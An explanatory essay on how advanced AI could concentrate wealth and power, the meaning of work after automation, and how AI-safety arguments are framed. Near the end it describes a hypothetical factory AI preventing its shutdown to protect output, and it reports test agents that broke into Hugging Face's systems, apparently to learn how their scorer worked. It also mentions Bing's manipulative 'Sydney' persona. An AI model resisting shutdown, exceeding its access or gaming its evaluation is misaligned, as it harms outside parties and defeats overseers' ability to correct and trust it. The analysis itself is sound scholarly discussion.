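Economists measure this difference by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Adding capital raises the owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States, but they expect advanced AI to make replacement easier.

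Share ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If all income followed share ownership, the poorer half would get $1 in every $100. Many people in the poorer half own homes, but Trammell and Patel don't expect an ordinary house to gain much value from automation.

The gap could then keep growing. Suppose one family has $10 million and earns 10 per cent a year, while another has $100,000 and earns 7 per cent. If neither spends anything, the first family goes from being 100 times as rich as the second to about 400 times as rich in 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences in returns partly because small investors can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Today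 the poorer family's children might catch up by earning high salaries, but they couldn't do so in a world without wages.

Poor countries would also lose their means of catching up with rich ones. They have grown by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive, which would help little if nobody needed the workers. Each country's relative income would then depend mostly on how much capital it had at the start.

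Trammell and Patel therefore propose a tax on capital with rates that rise steeply with wealth. They also want to tax large inheritances and top up small ones. The capital tax would have to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, after around a decade she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other. At 100 per cent, which might be possible with robots that build robots, this takes less than a year.

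Land can't move abroad, but only about 5 per cent of the world's income comes from land and other natural resources. A tax on them can't raise more than that unless rents rise a great deal, as Barnett expects.

### What the critics dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income would fall close to zero only under extreme assumptions. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If investors also want 3 per cent as a reward for waiting, the next machine has to earn 33 per cent of its value a year, however many machines there already are. If the return falls below that, investors stop adding to the stock of machines. Capital might then get 70 or 80 per cent of income, but not all of it.

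That would make a large difference to workers. If output rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 per cent to 20, total wages would still more than triple. But the argument about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Hardware becomes obsolete largely because the same money now buys more computing power, and in Restrepo's model more computing power lowers the labour share.

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers in the meantime. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax on capital income means a machine has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so nobody replaces the machines that earn less. Workers are left with less equipment, produce less and earn less. A global agreement could stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

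This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people live on wages. It matters less once wages are a small part of people's income, although the tax would still slow growth. The argument also leaves out how the government uses the revenue, since workers who lose £500 in wages but receive £2,000 of that revenue are better off.

Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives to taxing capital. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, would not discourage saving. They still prefer to tax capital because a consumption tax would let ownership become ever more concentrated, and they think political power would then become concentrated too.

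The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts assumptions that both sides make. Trammell and Patel assume that people will go on owning the machines, that courts will protect property on any scale, and that a human government will be able to collect taxes. If AI systems could own property, for example, he argues that they would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything.

He also cares less about inequality as such. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, as long as they could not use their wealth to rule him. He thinks poverty would be easy to prevent, because such a rich economy could support everyone with "a very small tax" if somebody could enforce it.

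### How small the tax could be

The International Monetary Fund estimated world output at about $117 trillion in 2025. If the economy were ten times as large, a 2 per cent levy on output would raise $23.4 trillion a year. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, that would be about $2,850 each, or $11,400 for a family of four.

| Levy on world output | Yearly payment at today's output | Yearly payment at ten times today's output |
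|---|---|---|
| 2% | $285 | $2,850 |
| 5% | $710 | $7,100 |
| 11% | $1,570 | $15,700 |

At today's prices, $2,850 a year would end extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, but it would not support someone in a rich country. The official American poverty line for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025, and paying everyone in the world that much would take a levy of 11 per cent. That is still a modest share, since rich countries already collect about a third of their output in taxes.

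The payments would buy less if competition from machines drove up the price of land. In Barnett's example, the rent for one woman's land rises to £1,000 a day, so $2,850 would last her about two days. The levy would then have to rise with rents, or governments would have to keep some land out of the competition.

It is also a large political assumption that the money would be shared worldwide. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. If most of the machines were in a few countries, people everywhere else would depend on those countries' willingness to send several times as much.

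With enough growth, a fairly small share of output could feed and house everyone. It is much less clear who would make the machines' owners give up that share every year to people who had nothing to offer in return.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies would lose much of their reason to look after ordinary people once AI brought in the money. People now bring them money as workers, customers and taxpayers, and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine use "the intelligence curse" to mean the resulting incentive to invest in AI instead of people.

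Suppose a state spends £80,000 on a girl's schooling, and as a result she pays £5,000 a year more in tax over a 40-year career. The treasury gets £200,000 back, or nothing if no employer will ever hire her. The government may still pay for the school because parents vote for it or because ministers think it is right, but the school then has to compete for money with spending that brings a return. When people say that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine use this argument to reply that someone still has to pay those teachers.

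The same applies to companies. Technology firms have offered their engineers high salaries, free meals and laundry service because they needed scarce skills. A firm that can run more copies of a model has no such reason to be generous.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in other countries, that would be a sign the curse was taking hold.

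Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to make things worse. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Power and wealth became less concentrated when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm many ordinary men. An army of machines could reverse that change, because whoever controlled it would not need many soldiers.

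### What happened in oil states

Drago and Laine took the name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies. Some of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare two such states. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the oil money.

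Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he came to power in 1970, so he had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. On this account, oil income let a ruler neglect people only if he thought they couldn't remove him. Drago and Laine think AI would make the threat of rebellion an unreliable protection, because a government with automated surveillance and drones would have much less to fear from one. It could also stop paying once the danger had passed.

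Norway, by contrast, has saved over $1.7 trillion from oil in a public fund, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, warns against treating it as an easy model. Before it found oil, Norway already had a stable democracy, capable officials, little corruption and a press that watched the government. According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

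Some researchers doubt that oil weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that comparisons between countries are misleading, because oil states may have been autocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they grew more dependent on oil or minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so governments had little oil money to buy support or pay for repression.

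If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether governments or companies end up with the profits from AI. Governments that received most of the money would be in the position of oil states after 1970. If companies kept it, the greater danger might be that governments would come to depend on those companies.

The Gulf states also show that being useful doesn't guarantee influence, and that a state can provide well for people whose work it hardly needs. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, but they have no vote and few political rights. Citizens do far less of the work and receive free health care and well-paid public jobs. Qatar's rulers want citizens' loyalty and can send foreign workers home. But citizens have little say in how the emir governs, and they couldn't easily stop him if he decided to provide less.

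The evidence from oil states suggests that a country's institutions matter more than its source of income, which is fairly encouraging for established democracies. But even the richest oil state has human soldiers, police and officials, so none of these cases shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

### How people could lose power gradually

In Drago and Laine's account, a few powerful people stop caring about everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the powerful could lose control, without any AI system or person planning it.

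They describe two ways people keep the economy, culture and the state working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems can't run without people. They write that the second is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Consumers account for about 70 per cent of American spending, so companies make what people want. Consumers have money mainly because they work, and as AI takes over that work, less of the money goes to households. Companies also have reason to hand decisions to AI. If one supermarket chain has managers approve every order while its rival lets an AI system reorder stock every minute, the first chain may have to copy the second or close. People who expect AI to take over a job also stop training for it, so even fewer people can do it.

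Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get necessities, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too, because stories, customs and beliefs spread only when people pass them on. This limited the harm culture could do, since beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so an idea might spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting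 can make unrelated models behave the same way.

They think people could lose influence over culture even while human art flourished. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal in the countries around them although their artists have better tools and reach more people than before.

The state needs people to pay taxes, enforce the law and run its offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decide that a rule makes no sense in a particular case, but automated forces and offices might not. Elections could continue, but ministers would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters would find it harder to tell who had made a decision or how to change it.

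Kulveit and colleagues think an economy that stopped serving people could influence the government as easily as the government could correct the economy, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Even if the state does step in and replace lost wages with payments, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. The levy in the example above would therefore replace people's lost income but also give the government more power over them.

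Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Their paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. The part about the state has the best support, because oil states are at least a partial precedent, while the part about culture is more speculative.

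*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress while voters and workers still had enough power to change course. It could bring in a government that nationalised the AI companies, or cause a slump that cut off their funding.

### Whether people could keep power without being needed

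The most obvious objection is that elections and laws would still exist. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a parliament elected by people without jobs could lawfully tax the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel think redistribution might even become easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because the public tends to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

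This works only as long as those who control the police and the army accept the results. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, concludes from this that democracy could weaken if AI took that power away.

Trammell and Patel answer that people can also get power from the ability to cause destruction, and that AI may spread this ability, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope societies can find a safer way to keep power widely shared, much as people started going to the gym when they stopped doing physical work.

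In a comment under the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objects that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If such threats worked, they would give the state a strong reason to control its population more tightly. The objection seems right, and it leaves the hope for a safer arrangement without much detail. Voters would probably be better protected if no single person or company could command the automated forces that enforce the law.

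AI systems might also represent the people who use them. Suppose a ministry wrongly cuts a woman's payments under a 900-page regulation. Her AI system could find the mistake, write the appeal and locate 10,000 other people with the same problem, work that now takes a team of lawyers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates like hers. Such delegates would be a good answer to the worry that laws will become too complicated for people to understand.

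Delegates would help less against differences in wealth. The ministry and the large companies would have AI systems too, probably with far more computing power. The woman also has to trust that her delegate serves her and not the company that sells it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people as a whole could lose influence even if every system did what its user wanted. An AI that helps a company replace its staff, for example, is doing what its user wants.

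Pensioners are a more practical counterexample. They no longer work, but their votes give them political influence, and older people vote at higher rates than the young. Britain's "triple lock" promises to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth and 2.5 per cent, and politicians are reluctant to abandon it even though it is expensive. A simple version of the intelligence curse, in which governments serve only those who bring in money, is therefore false.

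But pensioners live among workers, who include their children and who expect to retire themselves. Those workers vote too, and the government needs them. If nobody worked, no such group could take the pensioners' side, and the owners of machines would have little reason to expect to need support one day. The example shows that people can defend their income by voting while a democracy works, but it is of little use in judging whether the democracy would survive.

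### What each remedy assumes

The proposals differ mainly in whom people would have to rely on.

| Remedy | What people would get | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A public fund that owns shares | Services or payments from the fund's profits | The government stays honest and answerable, and the fund can buy into the companies that grow |
| Shares that each person owns | Dividends paid directly to them | People keep their shares, and courts protect small owners |
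| A capital tax | Equal payments, and less concentrated ownership | Governments can find and value capital, and countries cooperate |
| Political safeguards | A continued say over decisions | Governments enforce the rules even when breaking them is profitable |

A public fund can provide a good income. Norway's government aims to spend about 3 per cent of its fund each year, and the fund holds $300,000 a person, so this comes to around $9,000 each. But a large fund also gives the state an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers, which is what Drago and Laine worry about. A fund solves the problem of income only where citizens already control the government.

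Regular dividends may create a group of voters who defend them, but a government can still cut them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year.

If each person owned shares directly, a governor couldn't cancel the dividend as easily, but people could sell their shares. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, every citizen received a voucher for shares, and many sold theirs cheaply to people who became very rich. A government could forbid such sales. Trammell and Patel consider a similar rule, limiting how fast people may spend their assets so that they don't use up what they and their heirs will live on.

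Both kinds of ownership could also fail if the shares were in the wrong companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs as it went on. Someone who owned a slice of today's stock market might own no part of the private companies that grew fastest. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for such companies to sell shares to the public, and for small investors to pool their money.

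A capital tax avoids this problem because it would apply to new fortunes as well as old ones. But it depends much more on cooperation between governments, because one large country that refused to join could attract much of the world's investment. Trammell and Patel warn that such a country might grow strong enough to ignore any sanctions.

Political safeguards are meant to protect all the other remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Drago and Laine also want to bring institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful. But human oversight slows decisions, which costs money. The more a country gives up to keep people in charge, the more its companies gain by evading the rules, and the more it may fall behind countries without them.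 Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

All these measures would be easier to introduce while employers and governments still need people. Workers can strike now, and governments depend on their taxes. Norway's experience also suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to persuade the machines' owners to share their income when nobody could offer them much in return.

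## Purpose and standing after machines are better

A public fund or a tax could replace people's wages, but a job also gives them a routine, people to see and a reason to think well of themselves. The fear that machines will leave people without purpose combines three different losses: income, the structure and company of a job, and being the best at something they value.

These losses can happen separately. A lottery winner who resigns gives up her routine and her colleagues but has more money than before. A chess grandmaster who can no longer beat the best computers still has tournaments, rivals and prize money, and has lost only the chance to be the strongest player in the world. A factory worker whose plant closes may lose his income, his routine and his standing as a skilled man in the same week, so we can't tell from his misery which loss caused it.

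### A village without work

The textile factory at Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down between July 1929 and February 1930. A team from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study* by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reports that three-quarters of the 478 families lived on unemployment payments and that their incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages.

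The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. The researchers watched 68 men walk down the main street around noon, and 39 of them stopped at least three times. When the men filled in time sheets, they could name getting up, meals and going to bed but had trouble accounting for the hours between. One described the end of his morning as "in the meantime midday comes around".

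Only three of the 32 women on the street stopped that often. Housework still filled and structured their days, so they had lost mainly money and company. Many wanted to return to the factory, even though they had once done the same housework late at night after eight hours there. A 29-year-old woman said she wanted to go back "not only for the money" but also because she felt shut in at home.

Poverty probably explains a good part of the apathy. Families the researchers classed as unbroken had 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult, while apathetic families had 19. The relief rules also punished activity. One man lost his payments after earning a little by playing the mouth organ. About sixty people had already emigrated, and the researchers thought those who stayed were less energetic. Some activities recovered, too. The theatre club put on four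 productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm.

Clavey (2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins in Austrian Marxism. Those politics might have influenced the researchers' portrait of a weary, resigned working class, though not the library's records.

### Separating the job from the pay

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service offered a guaranteed job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They then compared the two groups while only the early starters had jobs.

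The early starters had more income and security. They also scored higher on time structure, activity, social contact, recognition and a sense of shared purpose, while their physical health changed little, if at all. Comparisons with unemployed people in similar towns suggest that most of the gains lasted. Many participants renovated furniture or helped elderly residents for a social enterprise created for the programme. Apparently, people can get these benefits from a job that no ordinary employer would have offered. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the pay.

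An experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effects of work and income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some refugees paid work for about two months and others the same money without work. The work clearly improved mental wellbeing and the money alone did not. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But the camp offered very little else to do, and someone with a garden, a library card and friends nearby might miss a job less.

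In richer countries, unemployment is associated with poor mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's 2009 review found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 16 per cent of people with jobs. Retired people have no job either, but most cope much better. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found in German data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days changed little. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before.

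This suggests that much of the harm comes from failing to do what others expect. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also unemployed. Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that despair might set in sooner where only some people lost their jobs. If machines put everyone out of work, as Tao Lin expects, unemployment might be less shameful than it is now.

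O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite retirees as an example of how people can build an identity outside paid work through family, learning and civic life. The example is encouraging but incomplete. A retired bus driver can look back on forty years of driving, and his neighbours think he has earned his rest. A woman of 22 who has never had a job, and never will, has neither advantage.

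People may need only a little paid work to get its mental health benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that the risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent when people moved from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week. Working longer hours had no clear further benefit. If that link is causal, a society could share out a small amount of remaining work and keep much of the mental health benefit of having a job.

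### What people do with free money

O'Neill and colleagues prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which they fear could create a "meaning vacuum". Trials of regular cash payments partly test that fear.

In the largest recent American trial, reported by Eva Vivalt and colleagues in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50. Those who received $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

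Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they kept the money if they found work. Over a year of the trial, they worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group, but this difference is hard to interpret because Finland tightened its rules for other claimants during the trial. They also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey. In a German trial that ended in 2024, people who received €1,200 a month for three years kept working about 40 hours a week and became more satisfied with their lives.

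So free money does not seem to make people idle or miserable. But most of the American and German participants kept their jobs, and the Finns could still look for work. The payments were also temporary, which gave people a reason to keep up their careers. None of the trials shows how people would live on a permanent income when nobody would hire them.

### Chess and Go

People still play chess, though machines have replaced them as the best players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the gap has since grown. The best programs are rated around 3,600, while the highest rating a person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the standard formula, a player rated 700 points lower would score fewer than 2 points in 100 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing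 one another.

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, although many of these accounts are inactive. On the streaming site Twitch, people watched 41.2 million hours of chess between March and August 2020, four times as much as in the previous six months. The pandemic had a lot to do with that increase, so it can't be credited to machines. But the machines' superiority clearly didn't put people off, and it may have helped audiences, since a program can now show beginners which player is winning.

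The figures for Go, the East Asian board game, are less encouraging. The International Go Federation counted about 20 million active players in a 2016 survey. In Japan, the annual *White Paper on Leisure* put the number at roughly 6 million in 2010, 2.5 million in 2015 and under 2 million a few years later. Most of the fall came before March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, so AlphaGo can't have been the main cause.

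Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over its deductions from players' earnings, but he repeated in later interviews that losing to AI had taken away his enjoyment of the game. He had learned Go as an art in which two people make something together, and he no longer saw it that way.

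Other professionals played markedly better after AlphaGo, following decades in which the quality of play had changed little. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any person to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. After AlphaGo, players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same sequence, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

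Some of the improvement may come from memorising programs' moves, which a program would naturally rate highly. Still, the players kept thinking about Go after machines became better at it. Shin Jin-seo, who was a teenager when AlphaGo appeared and trained with such programs, became the world's leading player. Lee's reaction was sincere, but it may be most common among people who reached the top before the machines did.

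### Why a trade may be different

Machines have not replaced chess players, because the rules ban computer help during games. A grandmaster who consults a phone during a game is cheating, and spectators pay to see what two people can do without computer help. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the international federation does allow programs, and nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. Players can still choose which lines of play the program examines, but they have much less to contribute.

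Most trades resemble correspondence chess more than tournament chess. A patient wants the most accurate reading of her scan, and she would object if the hospital banned a better machine to keep the work interesting for radiologists. A radiologist could still read scans for pleasure, as people play chess, but his readings would no longer help anyone, and helping people was probably why he valued the skill.

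Games also support few people. Only a small number of chess players can live on prize money, while millions play for nothing. Chess is good evidence that people can enjoy and improve at something machines do better, but not that anyone will pay them to do it. The designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment likewise enjoyed making games, although their games sold for less than the AI's.

### Machines now reach the satisfying jobs

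People used to hope that machines would take the dull work and leave the rest. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on 417 American occupations. To measure satisfaction in each occupation, they averaged the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world better. They then compared satisfaction with two estimates of automation. One was Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. The other was Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 estimate of the share of tasks that language models and related software could help people do in half the time.

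On the 2013 estimates, average satisfaction was about 70 per cent for an occupation with no risk of automation and 53 per cent for one certain to be automated. On the 2023 estimates, it was about 60 per cent for an occupation with no exposed tasks and 64 per cent for one with all tasks exposed. The older estimates accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and the newer ones for only 1 per cent. The link between exposure and higher satisfaction is too weak to mean much, so language models seem to threaten satisfying and unsatisfying jobs about equally.

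The comparison has weaknesses. The satisfaction survey ran from 2013 to 2015, so it can't show how AI has changed the jobs since. Frey and Osborne also considered robots and other machinery, while Eloundou and colleagues looked only at software, so part of the change comes from the difference in technology. Doing a task faster also doesn't necessarily mean losing the job, since a teacher who marks essays in half the time still has hers and may like it more.

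Studies of tasks and working conditions reach similar conclusions. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and less exposed tasks with relationships and meeting people in person. The survey focused on computer work, so it left out much of the manual drudgery people do. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared 754 occupations and found that those more exposed to AI tended to be less dull, dirty or dangerous. For exposure to language models, the difference was no longer clear after Yu adjusted for physical demands, education, experience and pay.

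Using AI can also make a job less absorbing for the people who keep it. In *Configuration Work* (2025), eight people looked back on six months of using language models. Some had hoped to get rid of tedious work, but ended up copying, pasting and managing text they would once have written. A sample of eight can't show how common this is, but it does suggest that someone could keep her wage and colleagues and still lose the part of the job she was proud of.

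### Keynes and the fear of leisure

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes asked what people would do if they no longer needed to work. He expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times as rich within a century and thought a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. He worried that mankind, having evolved to struggle for a living, would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He feared a general nervous breakdown, like the one he saw among well-off wives whose wealth had relieved them of their tasks. He was hopeful about the long run, and thought people who had cultivated the art of living would enjoy the abundance.

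Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected, so his fear remains largely untested. The wives he cited are doubtful evidence, since custom kept many of them out of careers they might have wanted. Being rich also doesn't remove every necessity. A mother with a newborn has to get up at night however much money she has, so she would face the problem Keynes described only if a machine could do it for her.

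### Danaher's life of games

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of work, because he thinks most jobs are bad for people and getting worse. He is more worried that machines will also take over science, politics and other activities in which people achieve things. He proposes a life largely devoted to games, in a broad sense that includes sport, crafts and invented worlds.

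He builds on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but she accepts a rule that she must use a club. Because the difficulty comes from the rule, a machine that can put the ball in the hole every time doesn't spoil her round. Her skill, her friendships and her improvement are real, although nothing important depends on the result.

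Critics object that games lack this too. The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees that success in a difficult game is valuable, but thinks an equally difficult achievement is worth more if its goal is good in itself, as curing a disease is. Danaher can reply that if machines cure the diseases, people no longer have that choice, and playing games is better than pretending to be needed.

His answer doesn't extend to raising a child. Suppose a father's home system can tell a harmless fever from a dangerous one more reliably than he can. Golfers accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the game, but he couldn't justify switching the system off to make parenting more of a challenge, because his daughter's health matters for its own sake. Games could fill the time people now spend at work, but they would still need another account of what they do for those they love.

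### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything that is physically possible and people have solved their political problems. He argues that losing jobs would be the shallow part of the problem, because much of leisure also depends on effort that machines could make unnecessary. People who exercise for their health would have no reason to if a pill worked as well. Someone who enjoys choosing furniture might find that a machine knew her taste better than she did. Bostrom says machines could undermine parenting in the same way.

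He thinks a good deal would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that require effort, such as climbing a mountain on foot. Their ties to other people and to traditions would give them purposes too. A man who has promised his grandmother to sing at her ninetieth birthday can't keep the promise by sending a machine with a better voice, because she wants him to sing.

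Bostrom's account handles the case of the child better than Danaher's because it separates what a parent wants to happen from who has to do it. If a father wants his daughter to learn to read, a machine may teach her sooner than he could, but it can't take his place in the audience at her school play when she wants him there.

But she wants him there because he has looked after her. A girl whose machine had fed, taught and comforted her from birth might look for the machine in the audience instead. Parents might therefore have to keep doing some things that machines do better, so that the relationship can form. This is easy to justify when the child loses little, as with a bedtime story read in a tired voice, but very hard when a parent could miss an illness, so a sensible father would read the story himself and let the machine check the fever.

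## How the fear is framed in the debate on AI safety

People in the debate on AI safety draw different conclusions from the prediction that machines will surpass people. Some expect the machines to kill everyone, some expect people to become unnecessary, and some would welcome machines as successors. Others think the change will be slow, or that calling machines "superhuman" is harmful. Each of these conclusions depends on a further premise besides the machines' superiority, and that premise often goes unstated.

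### From better machines to human extinction

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a page called *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*. It sorts abilities by whether AI is better than all humans, better than most or worse than most. When the page was last updated, in September 2024, chess was in the first group, mathematics in the second and planning in the third. PauseAI expects AI to eventually outcompete every human "in every metric imaginable", and says that once people build such a system, "we will probably soon be dead".

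The list doesn't support that last step, because it covers only what AI can do. Chess programs have been better than all humans for decades, but they aren't hostile, and anyone can stop one by closing the laptop. A system that also diagnosed illnesses and drafted contracts better than anyone might still do only what people asked of it. To get from "better at everything" to "everyone dies", PauseAI needs roughly four more claims:

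1. The machines pursue goals over long periods without waiting for instructions.
2. Some of those goals conflict with what people need, because developers can't reliably control which goals a machine ends up with.
3. People don't notice the conflict in time, or can't correct the machines or switch them off.
4. The machines can get the resources to achieve their goals, and people don't survive the result.

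In these arguments, a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep a factory's output as high as possible. The factory would produce less if someone switched the system off, so preventing that would serve the goal. The researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker reply that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution, and machines needn't share it. That is a good answer to the idea that machines would crave power, but it doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, who assume only that a machine pursues its goal without limit. The main disagreement is over whether developers will build such machines or can avoid doing so.

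In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The agents did serious harm without any sign of hostility, and nobody at OpenAI stopped them for several days. But the incident doesn't show that people would be unable to stop such agents once they knew what the agents were doing.

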